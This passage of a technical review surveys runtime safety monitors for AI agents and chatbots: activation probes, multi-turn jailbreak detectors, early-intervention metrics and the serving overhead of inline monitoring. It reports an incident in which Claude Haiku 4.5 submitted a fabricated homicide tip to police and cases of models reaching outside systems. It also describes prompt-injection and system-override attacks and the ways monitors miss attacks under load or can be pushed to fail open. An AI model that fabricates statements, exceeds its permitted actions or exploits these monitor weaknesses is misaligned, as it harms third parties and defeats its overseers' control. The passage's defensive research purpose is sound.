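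The table gives macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe runs), averaged over six benchmarks. All TACIT figures are for Qwen3-4B.

| Monitor | Training included all six benchmarks | Tested benchmark left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, as released | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| TACIT, one probe | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT, several probes | 85.4 | 63.3 |
| TACIT, many layers | 86.2 | 65.7 |
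| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned to write a verdict | 84.2 | – |

AgentDoG was the best of the three released guard models. Its two scores differ because the second test used more runs. The headings describe only the training of the other systems.

Most of TACIT's lead in the first column probably comes from its training data. When Qwen3-4B was fine-tuned on the same runs, its written verdicts scored 84.2, close to TACIT's best result. On TraceSafe, they beat the many-layer version of TACIT by 89.6 to 86.5. So although the guard models failed on the matched pairs, written verdicts can identify unsafe tool use when the model has suitable training.

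TACIT's lead over AgentDoG shrinks to 4.6 points on benchmarks left out of training. Its average there combines scores of 89.4 and 84.3 on two benchmarks with scores between 48 and 59 on the other four. The lowest score was on TraceSafe, where random guessing would do about as well. Qwen3-4B's activations contain a clear signal for poor tool descriptions, but a probe trained on the other five benchmarks didn't learn to use it.

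AgentDojo is closer to the invoice problem. An AgentDojo run counts as unsafe only if the agent follows an instruction planted in a tool's output, and some safe runs contain the same planted text. When the training data included AgentDojo, the many-layer version scored 76.9, the single probe 65.1, and the best guard model 62.5. Information from several layers seems to help when the harm depends on where an instruction came from.

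### Unfinished and very long runs

A verdict on a finished run comes too late to stop the agent from sending an email or making a payment. TACIT can also score an unfinished run, because later text doesn't change earlier activations. Jiao and Anderson tried this on two examples. In one, an agent searched for a user's note, which contained a planted request to email out the user's search history. The score rose from 0.31 to 0.98 after the search, before the agent sent anything. In the other, the score was already 0.81 when a patient asked for help adjusting a neural implant, before the agent had done anything wrong. Jiao and Anderson leave setting thresholds for unfinished runs to future work, because the benchmarks label only whole runs.

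Alfano and colleagues trained the same probe design twice, once with a label for each chunk of a session and once with one label for the whole session. They measured AUROC over false alarm rates up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe trained on session labels was slightly better at classifying whole sessions (0.958 against 0.947) but far worse at finding the harmful chunks of the model's own work (0.614 against 0.863). A good score on whole sessions is therefore weak evidence that a probe can identify which chunks were harmful.

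TACIT reads at most 16,384 tokens and cuts the middle out of longer runs. This usually keeps the original instructions and the final actions, but it may remove a permission that the user gave or withdrew partway through. The paper doesn't break down its results by length, so they don't show how well one summary works for runs of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### Conversations that turn harmful gradually

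Users can also spread a harmful request over many messages that each look innocent. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a text monitor built to detect this. A small language model encodes up to 256 tokens of each turn separately, producing a summary of 768 numbers for the turn and a list of numbers for each token. A second network compares the summaries of the last 24 turns and can also use the lists for individual tokens.

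Encoding the turns separately reduces computation because tokens are compared only within their own turn. For 24 full turns, this takes about 1.6 million comparisons per layer, instead of the roughly 38 million needed to compare every token with every other. The second network adds relatively little computation.

On 14,038 conversations, the detector caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3% and flagged 5.8%. Replacing the second network with a plain average of the turn summaries lowered detection to 75.6% and raised false alarms to 4.6%, so averaging can dilute a signal across turns just as it does across tokens. A version that compared the summaries but couldn't use individual tokens still caught 90.8%, though it flagged 5.1% of harmless conversations. Most of the detection therefore comes from comparing turns, and the token-level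 detail mainly reduces false alarms.

The comparison with Claude favours the detector because the detector was trained on nearly 100,000 conversations that included the same types of attack. More than half of the jailbreaks in the test were synthetic. Most of the conversations were short, with a median of eight turns, so the 24-turn limit would have cut off the opening of only a few. The detector classifies a conversation without the final answer, so it could in principle block that answer, but the study doesn't measure how early in a conversation it would flag an attack.

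*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) applies the same kind of stopping rule as Schirmer and colleagues' to each turn and calibrates the threshold in a similar way. The operator collects malicious conversations and marks the first harmful answer in each. An alarm that comes after the user has received that answer counts as a miss, unlike in Schirmer and colleagues' method. With 60 conversations and a target of 90%, the threshold must stop at least 55 of the attacks in time. The guarantee again holds only if new attacks resemble the old ones. Stopping every conversation at the first turn would also satisfy the guarantee, so the operator has to measure the false alarm rate separately.

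Conf-Guard scores each turn using an existing safety classifier and a measure of how unusual the turn is compared with harmless ones, either added together or used separately. In most versions, both depend only on the current turn, so the system reacts to the most suspicious turn so far and does not accumulate weak evidence. This suited the automated attacks in the tests, because the attacking model had instructions to make its last message a jailbreak attempt.

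The researchers compared systems at thresholds that stopped 5% of harmless conversations. Between 3% and 13% of the automated attacks still produced a harmful answer. The rates were 20% and 47% on two test sets built from human attackers' prompts. The guarantee held in most but not all cases when the researchers calibrated the system on some attack strategies and tested it on others.

They also tested the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 with and without the earlier turns. Adding the history let more attacks through in nine of 12 comparisons. In one, the share that succeeded rose from 23% to 61%. This small model may be bad at using long inputs, but the result shows that a monitor given more context won't necessarily use it well. Hu and colleagues' detector, by contrast, was trained to compare turns.

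*SpecGuard* (2026) describes another text monitor that tracks evidence from turn to turn. With this evidence, it detected more harmful dialogues by both the midpoint and the end on all three datasets. Its F1 didn't fall in the longest dialogues, but that group included dialogues as short as five turns.

### When a monitor needs its own record

The TraceSafe pairs show that a last-token activation can replace a long memory under favourable conditions. The relevant text was still in the model's context, and the researchers had labelled examples of the exact relation they wanted to detect. In Chrabąszcz and colleagues' study of reasoning models, however, keeping the highest value of each feature worked better than reading only the last token.

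The probe with memory that Alfano and colleagues built for Beam keeps a record of 128 numbers, which it updates at every token:

mₜ = (1 − zₜ) mₜ₋₁ + zₜ cₜ

Here m is the memory, c is the new information from the current token, and z, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the memory the new information replaces. The update resembles an EMA, except that the probe calculates a new z for each token and each number in the memory. In an EMA with a fixed weight of 0.118, evidence from 100 tokens ago keeps only a few millionths of its original weight. A learned memory can retain that evidence if z stays close to zero during the harmless text that follows.

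The probe with memory had a larger advantage at a strict threshold, chosen to flag 1% of harmless sessions. It then caught 65% of harmful chunks, compared with 50% for the probe without memory, and the two flagged similar shares of harmless chunks. But the two probes performed about equally well when trained on only 10,000 labelled chunks, and the gap appeared only with more data. A probe that could attend to the activations of all earlier tokens was no better at finding harmful chunks than the one with a 128-number memory. An operator with enough labels may therefore not need to store the full history of activations.

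A separate record is essential once earlier text leaves the model's context. Many agent systems replace old messages with a short summary when the context fills up, and new sessions often start without the old messages. If the summary leaves out that the user authorised only a check of the invoice, later activations can't contain that fact. A running memory could preserve it, but only if the operator carries the memory over. The memory in Alfano and colleagues' probe starts from zero in each conversation.

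Detecting harm that depends on a running total also calls for a record. If an agent splits a forbidden transfer into ten small payments, each call may look acceptable, and the activation at the tenth may not contain the sum. Ordinary software can add up the payments exactly. It can also store what the user has authorised and check each payment call against that record before the call runs. This check would catch the unauthorised invoice payment after any number of steps, but only if the operator had anticipated that payments would need permission.

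## Agents: an alarm before the harmful step

With an agent, an alarm that comes one step late can be useless. The agent usually can't take back an email it has sent, a file it deletes may have no backup, and a check on a payment helps only if it finishes before the money leaves the account. A chatbot's operator has more leeway, because they can hold back the newest words or remove an answer from the screen.

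The natural time to check is just before each action. The model writes a tool call as text, with the tool's name and details such as a recipient and an amount, and a separate program then carries it out. Once the call is complete, it has no effect until the program runs it. The check has to be inline, so that the program waits for the result.

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) defines the monitor's task as judging a proposed tool call before it runs, given the agent's earlier actions and their results, the user's request and, if available, the tool descriptions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier already in use that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

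### Marking the first harmful step

To measure whether an alarm comes in time, researchers need to know where each run turned harmful, which a label for the complete run doesn't show. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects 9,429 runs by coding agents and marks each harmful run's divergence point, the first step that violates the agent's instructions.

GPT-4o and Claude 3 wrote the runs from 127 incident patterns, drawn from the researchers' experience with agents and from public databases of attacks and AI failures. For each incident, a model wrote one run in which the agent completes a task honestly and one in which it commits a violation, such as sending passwords to an outside address, at a randomly chosen step. Another model instance then independently located the violation, and reviewers with a security background settled disagreements. The reviewers'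 agreement on the divergence point was 0.82, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The runs are only 3 to 20 steps long, and they were invented rather than recorded from agents working on real systems. Their divergence points are probably clearer than those of real runs, where an agent may drift into harm gradually.

### The Early Intervention Rate

Felicia and colleagues measure timing with the Early Intervention Rate (EIR). If r is the divergence point,

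EIR = harmful runs with a first alarm from step r to step r + 3 / harmful runs with any alarm

The three extra steps are meant to allow for the time a person or an automatic switch needs to stop the agent. An alarm before step r doesn't count as early intervention, because the agent has not yet done anything wrong.

Suppose 100 harmful runs all diverge at step 6, and two monitors each catch 80 of them. Monitor A raises its first alarm between steps 6 and 9 in 72 runs. Monitor B does so in only 16, and in the other 64 its first alarm comes at step 15, after the agent has sent a customer database to an outsider. Both monitors have a detection rate of 80%, but A's EIR is 72/80 = 0.90 and B's is 16/80 = 0.20.

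The EIR counts only detected runs, so a monitor that misses most harmful runs can still have a high EIR. If Monitor C detects ten runs, nine of them in time, its EIR is also 0.90. Multiplying the EIR by the detection rate gives the share of all harmful runs detected in time, which is 72% for A, 16% for B and 9% for C.

An alarm inside the window can still be too late to prevent harm. In StepShield's tests, the monitor judges each action before it runs, so an alarm at step 6 could block the first harmful call. If that call deletes a database, an alarm at step 7 counts as early even though it comes after the deletion.

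### Which monitors raised the alarm in time

The researchers tested four monitors on 108 harmful and 108 clean runs, with incident patterns they had not used to develop the monitors. All four read the text of the steps, not activations, so the results don't show how quickly a probe would react.

One monitor looks for 847 suspicious text patterns, and another enforces 23 categories of rules, such as a ban on writing files outside a permitted folder. A third uses GPT-4.1-mini to judge each step. The fourth is a cascade that checks the text patterns first and uses GPT-4.1-mini only for steps where the patterns are inconclusive.

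| Monitor | Harmful runs caught | Clean runs flagged | EIR | Harmful runs caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 86% | 78% | 0.23 | 20% |
| Rules | 24% | 25% | 0.08 | 2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95% | 6% | 0.89 | 85% |
| Cascade | 76% | 44% | 0.40 | 30% |

The pattern monitor had a low EIR mainly because its alarms came too early. On average, its first alarm came five steps before the divergence point, usually in response to harmless code. An alarm at a random step would have given an EIR of about 0.24. Stopping the agent at these early alarms would have prevented the harm, but it would also have stopped most of the clean runs.

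The cascade had the same problem because its first stage could raise an alarm without running GPT-4.1-mini. In Claude's cascade, the probe's alarm only triggers a second check.

Comparing two judges shows why the EIR should be read alongside the detection rate. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with OpenAI's o4-mini raised the EIR to 0.97 but lowered the detection rate to 88%, so the share of harmful runs caught in time stayed at about 85%. The advantage of o4-mini was that it flagged only one of the 108 clean runs.

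That 85% may be too optimistic. On a larger set of 639 harmful and 639 clean runs, GPT-4.1-mini caught 62% of the harmful runs with an EIR of 0.59, so it caught only about 37% in time. It also flagged 36% of the clean runs. Felicia and colleagues prefer the smaller test because they developed the detection patterns on incidents from the larger set. This could explain why the pattern monitor raised fewer false alarms on the larger set, but it doesn't clearly explain why GPT-4.1-mini, a general language model, did so much worse on it.

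The larger set also shows how much the result depends on the three-step allowance. With a one-step allowance, GPT-4.1-mini's EIR fell to 0.34, so it caught at most about a fifth of the harmful runs by the step after the divergence point. When the first harmful action can't be undone, the one-step figure is more relevant than the standard EIR.

False alarms would add up over longer runs. If GPT-4.1-mini kept the same false-alarm rate per step and its errors were independent, it would flag about 60% of clean 200-step runs.

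### A warning before the agent writes the command

The StepShield monitors judge an action after the agent has written it. *Agent MechSuits* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether activations could give an earlier warning. Its agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and controlled a computer by typing commands. They worked on 98 malicious and 96 harmless tasks in isolated test environments.

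Before the agent writes each action, a linear probe reads the last token's activation at one layer. The activation is computed from the user's request, the earlier actions and their results, but not the action that comes next. The researchers labelled an action harmful if it directly carried out part of an attack. On new tasks, the probe predicted this label correctly in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

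They then gave the probe a harder test with look-ahead labels, which mark a step as positive if the next action is harmful. They applied the existing probe a step earlier, without training a new one on these labels. It flagged 12 of 13 cases for Llama and 30 of 31 for Qwen. Over five training runs, the averages were 96.9% and 89.7%. There were no cases for Gemma, which tended to attempt the whole attack in its first command.

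The main look-ahead result, which the paper calls "accuracy", is only a detection rate. A harmful action followed in all 44 cases, so the test provides no false alarm rate, and a probe that always raised an alarm would have scored 100%.

The probe may also have recognised the malicious request without anticipating the next action. Its training examples from malicious tasks included only harmful actions and refusals, not harmless preparation, so it could do well by learning to flag any malicious task that the agent hasn't refused. In another experiment, the probe didn't reliably raise an alarm when the user's request was harmless and the malicious instruction came from material the agent read, which fits this explanation. A better test of whether the probe anticipates actions would include preparatory steps that don't lead directly to a harmful action.

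### What happens after the alarm

In Agent MechSuits, an alarm changes the model's activations before it writes the next command. If h is the activation of one token, the system replaces it with

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a vector with ones in the ten positions where the probe's weights for harmful and harmless steps differ most, and zeros elsewhere. Another language model tries about eight values of α per alarm and scores each resulting action for safety and usefulness.

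The researchers tested this at the first harmful step of each malicious task. The share of actions that remained harmful fell from 86% to 13%, averaged over the three models. However, the share of outputs that broke off or repeated themselves rose from 2% to 19%. The full system also stopped the agents from completing 4% to 9% of the harmless tasks they could otherwise complete.

Some of the benefit may come from disturbing the model in any way. Changing the activations in a random direction reduced harmful actions from 74% to 40% for Llama and from 91% to 30% for Qwen. The chosen positions worked better, reducing harmful actions to 17% and 4%.

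Blocking the call is simpler and more predictable, because the harmful action never runs. But if an attacker has planted an instruction in a document, ending the task also deprives the user of the result. ToolSafe instead sends the monitor's warning back to the agent and lets it choose another action. Its monitor, a language model that reads text, also judges whether the user's request is harmful and whether the proposed call is connected to an attack.

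Mou and colleagues report that this feedback reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average and improved the completion of harmless tasks under attack by about 10%. The monitor also has to check every new attempt, since the agent may find another way to carry out the attacker's instruction.

### Reading the finished tool call

A probe can also run after the agent has written the call, when the last token's activation can reflect the exact details of the proposed action. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes of this kind on 18 models with 750 examples each, but excluded the least reliable models from the probe analysis.

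The probes were meant to detect incorrect tool calls, not harmful ones. The errors included calls to nonexistent tools, unnecessary calls, missing details, and wrong values in the right format. Ordinary software can catch some of these errors, but it can't easily detect when an agent has entered a wrong date that looks plausible.

Most probes had an AUROC above 0.80, and the average was about 0.06 higher in models with 70 billion parameters than in those with about 8 billion. Probes on the middle to late layers did best. Probes trained on some types of error and tested on others still had an AUROC above 0.75 for many models.

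These probes would raise too many false alarms to block calls by themselves. When set to catch 90% of errors, they flagged an average of 34% of correct calls from the largest models and 50% to 60% from the smaller ones. If 10% of a large model's calls were wrong, fewer than a quarter of the flagged calls would be wrong. That may be enough to justify asking the agent to check its work, but not cancelling the action.

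An action can be harmful without being an error. A payment to the wrong account is both, but a tool call that carries out an attacker's instruction may contain no error in the tool's name or details, so there is no clear reason to expect a probe trained on ordinary mistakes to flag it.

### Tests under adversarial conditions

In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) tested whether a probe trained only on ordinary runs could still recognise incorrect tool calls during an attack. They used tasks from AgentDojo and counted a call as incorrect if it didn't match the benchmark's reference solution. Their probe read the hidden state at the last prompt token, before the agent began writing the call, so it had less information than the probes of Yeats and colleagues.

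The probe was only moderately accurate without an attack, and one kind of attack made it useless. The table gives AUROC for Qwen2.5-14B. Token entropy measures the model's average uncertainty about each token as it wrote the call.

| Condition | Probe | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.695 | 0.736 |
| Prompt injection | 0.702 | 0.763 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.731 | 0.759 |
| System override | 0.431 | 0.758 |

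Under system override, the probe ranked incorrect calls below correct ones slightly more often than above them, while token entropy still worked. This was the only condition in which the probe differed significantly from the simpler measures after correction for multiple comparisons. The probe's performance dropped less on the other two models, Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, under the same attack.

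The probe may have been weak because it read only the final layer, which Yeats and colleagues found was not the best place to look, and because it had few training examples. Token entropy also had the advantage of using the finished call. The experiment shows that good results on ordinary runs don't guarantee that a probe will work under attack, though it doesn't show that every tool-call probe would fail. Bhandari and Lingthep analysed stored runs and didn't test whether blocking the flagged calls would reduce harm.

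### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to the Associated Press's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model had been assigned to generate example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave no description of the killer.

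Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model had instructions not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but that these "did not rule out form submissions". The police said the tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

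Anthropic disclosed the case on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. No check stopped the model from submitting the form, and it isn't clear how Anthropic later found the run.

There is also no evidence that a probe would have caught it. The call may have been technically correct, and a probe for tool errors might not detect a false statement in it. A rule requiring human approval for every form submitted on a live website would have paused the submission, with no need to determine whether the tip was true. It would also have paused many harmless submissions, and the software would have needed to detect reliably when a click submits a form.

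Reviewing runs afterwards can take even longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers separate cases in which Claude models gained access to outside systems. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts missed an incident from January 2026. Anthropic found it only in August, after gathering more transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator.

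Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found the known incidents again but no others as severe or worse. Such a search can show how often a problem occurred and whom to notify. After the Philadelphia case and the others disclosed with it, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

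## Undercurrent: the cost of monitoring inside a serving system

To block a tool call or cut off an answer, the system has to wait for the monitor's result, so the monitor must be fast as well as accurate. A probe does very little arithmetic, but in a live service, getting the right activations out of a system that is serving many users at once can take longer than the arithmetic. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that runs probes while a model generates text. The operator supplies the trained probes, and a configuration file lists which layers and tokens each one reads. Khatri works at Wrynx, which makes the library, and the timings come from the company's own tests.

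### Why counting operations isn't enough

A linear probe needs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each number it reads. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. A probe that reads every layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

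In Khatri's tests, which ran GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a laptop processor, running time grew much more slowly than the operation count. One probe only measured the length of each activation, which takes about 1,500 operations, and it took 24 microseconds per activation. The other was a small neural network that needs about 390,000 operations, close to the count for the all-layer probe above, and it took about 160 microseconds. The second probe did 256 times as much arithmetic but took only about seven times as long, presumably because the simpler probe spent most of its time on fixed overhead, such as starting the calculation.

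Eight of the neural probes added 1.28 ms to the 47 ms that GPT-2 took for each token, or 2.7%. If the model took only 10 ms per token, the same 1.28 ms would add 13%. A graphics processor (GPU) would also run the probes faster, but Khatri has not measured the overhead on one. On the laptop, the effect on total speed was too small to measure. Every monitored version ran within 7% of the unmonitored speed, and some ran faster, so timing the probes directly is more informative.

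Khatri estimates the time that inline probes add to each step as

added time = activations read × (time to copy one + time to run the probe)

The 1.28 ms covers only the last part, for one user. If the library ran the same eight probes one after another for each of 64 users, they would add 82 ms to every step. Alfano and colleagues lost 4.8% of output with 64 users, so this delay can be avoided, depending on where and how the probes run.

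### Matching activations to requests

Serving engines such as vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, process many users' tokens together. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) explain in *OrigaMI* that the engine assembles a new batch at every step, mixing prompt tokens from some users with newly generated tokens from others. Each layer then produces one large table of activations, with a row for each token but no label showing which user the token belongs to.

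Undercurrent uses the engine's schedule to match each row to a user. Suppose the engine has processed 1,000 tokens of Ana's prompt and now processes the next 500, along with one new token of Ben's answer. Counting from zero, rows 0 to 499 are positions 1,000 to 1,499 of Ana's prompt, and row 500 is Ben's token. At the next step, a third user's tokens may fill Ana's rows, so the library has to repeat the matching at every step. A mistake would add one user's scores to another user's running average, and the monitor could then stop the wrong answer.

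The library also has to read the right numbers. In vLLM's version of Llama, each layer passes on two lists of numbers, and the activation that a probe normally reads is their sum. A simple monitor would read only the first list and still produce scores, but they would be meaningless. Khatri checks for this error by comparing vLLM's activations with those from a second engine, which must agree to within 0.1%.

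Undercurrent then copies the activations from the GPU to the CPU, where the probes run. For Llama-3.1-8B, one layer's activation takes 16 kilobytes per token in the format the library uses. A 100,000-token prompt would therefore require copying 1.6 gigabytes for one layer, or 52 gigabytes for all 32.

### Keeping the probe on the GPU

The CPU normally starts each GPU operation separately. To save time, serving engines record the operations for a whole step as a CUDA graph and replay them together. A replay runs no Python code, so a monitor written in Python doesn't run during it. Undercurrent's vLLM version, which Khatri describes as experimental, works only with CUDA graphs turned off.

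Running without CUDA graphs can slow generation considerably. Blum and colleagues tested EasySteer, a tool that changes activations inside vLLM, on Llama-3.1-8B. Without CUDA graphs, it raised the average time between tokens by 148% to 510%, although some of that increase may come from the tool's own code.

OrigaMI instead builds the probe into the recorded operations and copies out only the score, which takes a few bytes per request. In tests on four models with nine tools that read or change activations, it reduced throughput by an average of 1.8%, and a probe on one layer had some of the lowest overhead. More elaborate ways of reading activations add more overhead. A sparse autoencoder, which translates each activation into a much longer list of features, increased the time between tokens by 2.6% to 9.1% on one layer and by 13.5% to 42.8% on five.

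A monitor inside the recording can still be slow if it consists of many small operations. *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (2026) reports that the first version of a tool for measuring a model's attention memory cut throughput by 52.8%. The researchers then combined several dozen operations into one. A badly written safety probe could have the same problem.

Some operators may still want to export the activations, perhaps to run a larger monitor on other hardware. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes DMI-Lib, a system that copies activations to a separate area of GPU memory, then transfers them in the background. With DMI-Lib, exporting every layer's activations raised the time per token for Llama-3.1-8B from 7.0 to 7.3 ms on an H100 GPU. A plug-in that made the model wait for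 each transfer increased it five- to eightfold. Neither figure includes the time to run a probe.

### Inline and asynchronous probes

Undercurrent can run each probe inline or asynchronously. Only an inline probe can stop the request. An asynchronous one takes activations from a queue and logs its results.

Asynchronous execution moves the work elsewhere but doesn't remove it. In Khatri's test, the eight neural probes used 2.0 seconds of computing time per run when they ran asynchronously, compared with the 1.3 seconds or so predicted from their inline timings. They probably slowed down because they were competing with the model for the same processor.

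Inline probes can also slow down other users' requests. vLLM generates the next token for the whole batch together, so waiting 250 ms for a probe's result on one request delays every other request's next token by 250 ms. After an alarm, the flagged request generates at least one more token, and possibly a few under heavy load, because the engine schedules a complete step before it checks for cancelled requests. If the engine runs as a separate process, the activations can take up to one more step to reach the probe.

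Khatri's sample configuration combines the two modes. An inline probe reads the last prompt token and can stop the request before the answer gets going. An asynchronous probe then reads every second token of the answer. This division is sensible if the second probe is slow or its results only lead to a later review. To stop a harmful answer partway through, a monitor must be able to interrupt generation as well as log its results.

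### When the queue is full

Each asynchronous probe has its own queue for each request, which holds 32 activations by default. If the probe is slower than the model, the queue fills, and the operator can choose one of three policies for handling this. Khatri tested them with a queue of four activations and a deliberately slow probe that took 100 ms per activation, about twice as long as the model took to write a token.

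| Policy when the queue is full | Activations processed | Activations lost | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | – | – | 21.3 |
| Drop the oldest (default) | 479 | 529 | 20.6 |
| Drop the newest | 503 | 505 | 19.7 |
| Make generation wait | 1,008 | 0 | 9.9 |

Waiting for the probe cut throughput by 53%. The other two policies kept generation near its normal speed but lost half the evidence.

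The two dropping policies also differ in how old the activations are when the probe reads them. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens per second, the probe reads activations for ten of them per second, and the queue holds 32. If the library drops the newest activations, each one it accepts waits behind 32 others for 3.2 seconds, while the model writes 160 more tokens. If the library drops the oldest, new arrivals keep pushing old ones out, and the wait is only about 0.64 seconds, or 32 tokens. Dropping the oldest is therefore better for a monitor that must raise an alarm quickly.

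Lost activations also lengthen the window. When only one activation in five reaches the probe, a mean of 16 scores covers about 80 tokens, so a short harmful passage has less effect on the mean.

DMI-Lib can instead drop the records of whole requests, so the record of every other request stays complete. In an overload test, this reduced the added time from 692% to 55.8%. This suits research, where a sample is often enough. In a safety monitor, it would leave some users completely unmonitored, and an attacker could try to send harmful requests when the service is busy.

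### What each aggregation rule stores

The monitor has to keep a running record for each request while the engine works on others. The size of the record depends on the aggregation rule:

| Rule | Numbers stored per request |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 |
| EMA | 1, or 2 to keep its highest value as well |
| CUSUM | 1 |
| Mean of the whole text | 2 (the sum and the count) |
| 16-token mean | 16 |
| Attention over the whole text | 2 per head |
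| Attention in ten-token windows, ten heads | about 210 |

It may seem that attention over the whole text requires storing every earlier token, because each new token changes the share of the weight that all the others receive. Kramár and colleagues show that two running numbers per head are enough. One is Z, the sum of e^a over all tokens so far, where a determines how much a token counts. The other is A, the current weighted average of the values v. When a new token arrives, the probe updates them:

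Z′ = Z + e^a

A′ = A + (e^a / Z′)(v − A)

For example, if Z is 3, A is 0.2, and the new token has e^a = 1 and v = 1, then Z becomes 4 and A becomes 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4. In practice the probe stores the logarithm of Z, because Z can become too large for the computer to represent.

This update has the same form as an EMA, except that the weight of the new token is e^a / Z′ instead of a fixed number. As the text gets longer, Z grows and the weight shrinks. After 100,000 similar tokens, one more moves the average by about a hundred-thousandth of the difference between the token's value and the current average. This dilution made the Gemini attention probe miss attacks.

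Rolling attention needs more storage because it has to drop old tokens from the window. Each head keeps ten weights, ten values and the highest result so far. For ten heads, that is 210 numbers, which take less than a kilobyte, so memory is a poor reason to choose one rule over another.

Keeping the running record with the right text is harder. When a new prompt begins with text the engine has already processed, the engine often reuses its earlier work and computes no new activations for that part. Unless the operator has saved the record along with that work, the monitor will miss the beginning of the prompt.

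### Holding back output

The amount of harmful text that reaches the user depends on how many tokens the model generates in three periods: before the score crosses the threshold, while the verdict is pending, and between the verdict and the engine stopping. At 50 tokens per second, a verdict that takes half a second adds 25 tokens. If the score crosses the threshold after ten harmful tokens and vLLM generates one more before it stops, the total is 36. A faster verdict would reduce only the 25 tokens generated while it is pending.

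As in the TrajGuard example, the operator could keep the user from seeing any of these tokens by holding back the newest 36, which would delay the first words by 0.72 seconds.

Amazon's cloud service already does this with filters that read text. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default mode holds back one or more chunks of the answer until the filter has scanned them, which adds some delay. For agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default interval between checks of 50 characters, roughly a dozen tokens. A longer interval means fewer checks but larger chunks.

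In a cascade, the service can send each token immediately until the probe's score crosses the threshold, then withhold the rest while the larger classifier decides. Most users never notice a pause. In the example above, the service would withhold the 25 tokens written during the half-second wait, but the user would already have the ten that triggered the alarm.

A simpler approach is to send no output until the prompt has passed the check. In one of Khatri's demonstrations, a probe detected an insult during prefill, but GPT-2 still generated one token, a line break, before it stopped. With this approach, the user wouldn't see that token.

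### Reading every nth token

An operator can also save work by reading only some tokens. Reading every fourth token cuts the number of readings by three-quarters and delays the first reading of a harmful passage by at most three tokens.

For long passages, this loses little information because neighbouring scores tend to move together. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, averaging only every fourth score in the 16-token window raises the random spread of the mean from 0.78 to 0.80. If the scores were independent, the spread would double from 0.25 to 0.5.

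A monitor that reads every eighth token can miss short passages. It has only a 38% chance of reading any part of an invented date that is three tokens long, but it would still read six or seven tokens of a 50-token harmful passage.

Skipping tokens reduces overhead the most when each reading requires a slow probe or a copy to the main processor. A probe built into the GPU's recorded operations adds so little overhead that there may be no reason to skip any tokens, and skipping can also fail there. *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* describes a tool that was set to run on one call in 64 but recorded nothing during an entire test. The Python code meant to choose the calls ran only once, when the engine recorded the GPU operations, and it left the tool out of the recording. The measured overhead was zero because the tool never ran. Operators should therefore send test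 requests known to trigger the monitor, since low overhead may be a sign that it isn't working.

### When a probe fails

A probe may crash or take too long. Undercurrent lets the operator set a time limit for inline probes and choose what happens if a probe returns no verdict in time. Generation continues if the probe "fails open", and the request ends if it "fails closed". Khatri recommends failing open for monitors of quality and failing closed for safety checks where an unchecked answer would be worse than an incomplete one.

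For a monitor that checks every token, failing closed can be too strict. If one check in 10,000 fails at random, about 33% of harmless 4,000-token answers would have at least one failure and end early. One missing score barely affects a 16-token average, so the monitor could ignore it and stop the answer only if several in a row are missing. Failing closed makes more sense for a single check on a prompt or a tool call, because there are no other scores to rely on if that check fails.

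A probe that keeps failing would use up the full time limit at every token. To prevent this, Undercurrent counts consecutive failures and, after five, switches the probe to its default mode and records a warning. But Khatri says the default mode waits as long as the probe takes, so the switch could lengthen the delay if the probe is slow rather than broken. An operator who relies on a probe to fail closed should test whether it still does after the switch.

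The library counts failures across all requests, so one user's requests can change how the probe runs for everyone. An attacker who finds inputs that slow the probe down might be able to trigger the switch. Khatri advises against using a probe as the only safeguard and suggests running a text classifier alongside it. The classifier could take over when the probe fails, but the operator would need enough spare computing capacity to run it on all the traffic the probe normally screens.
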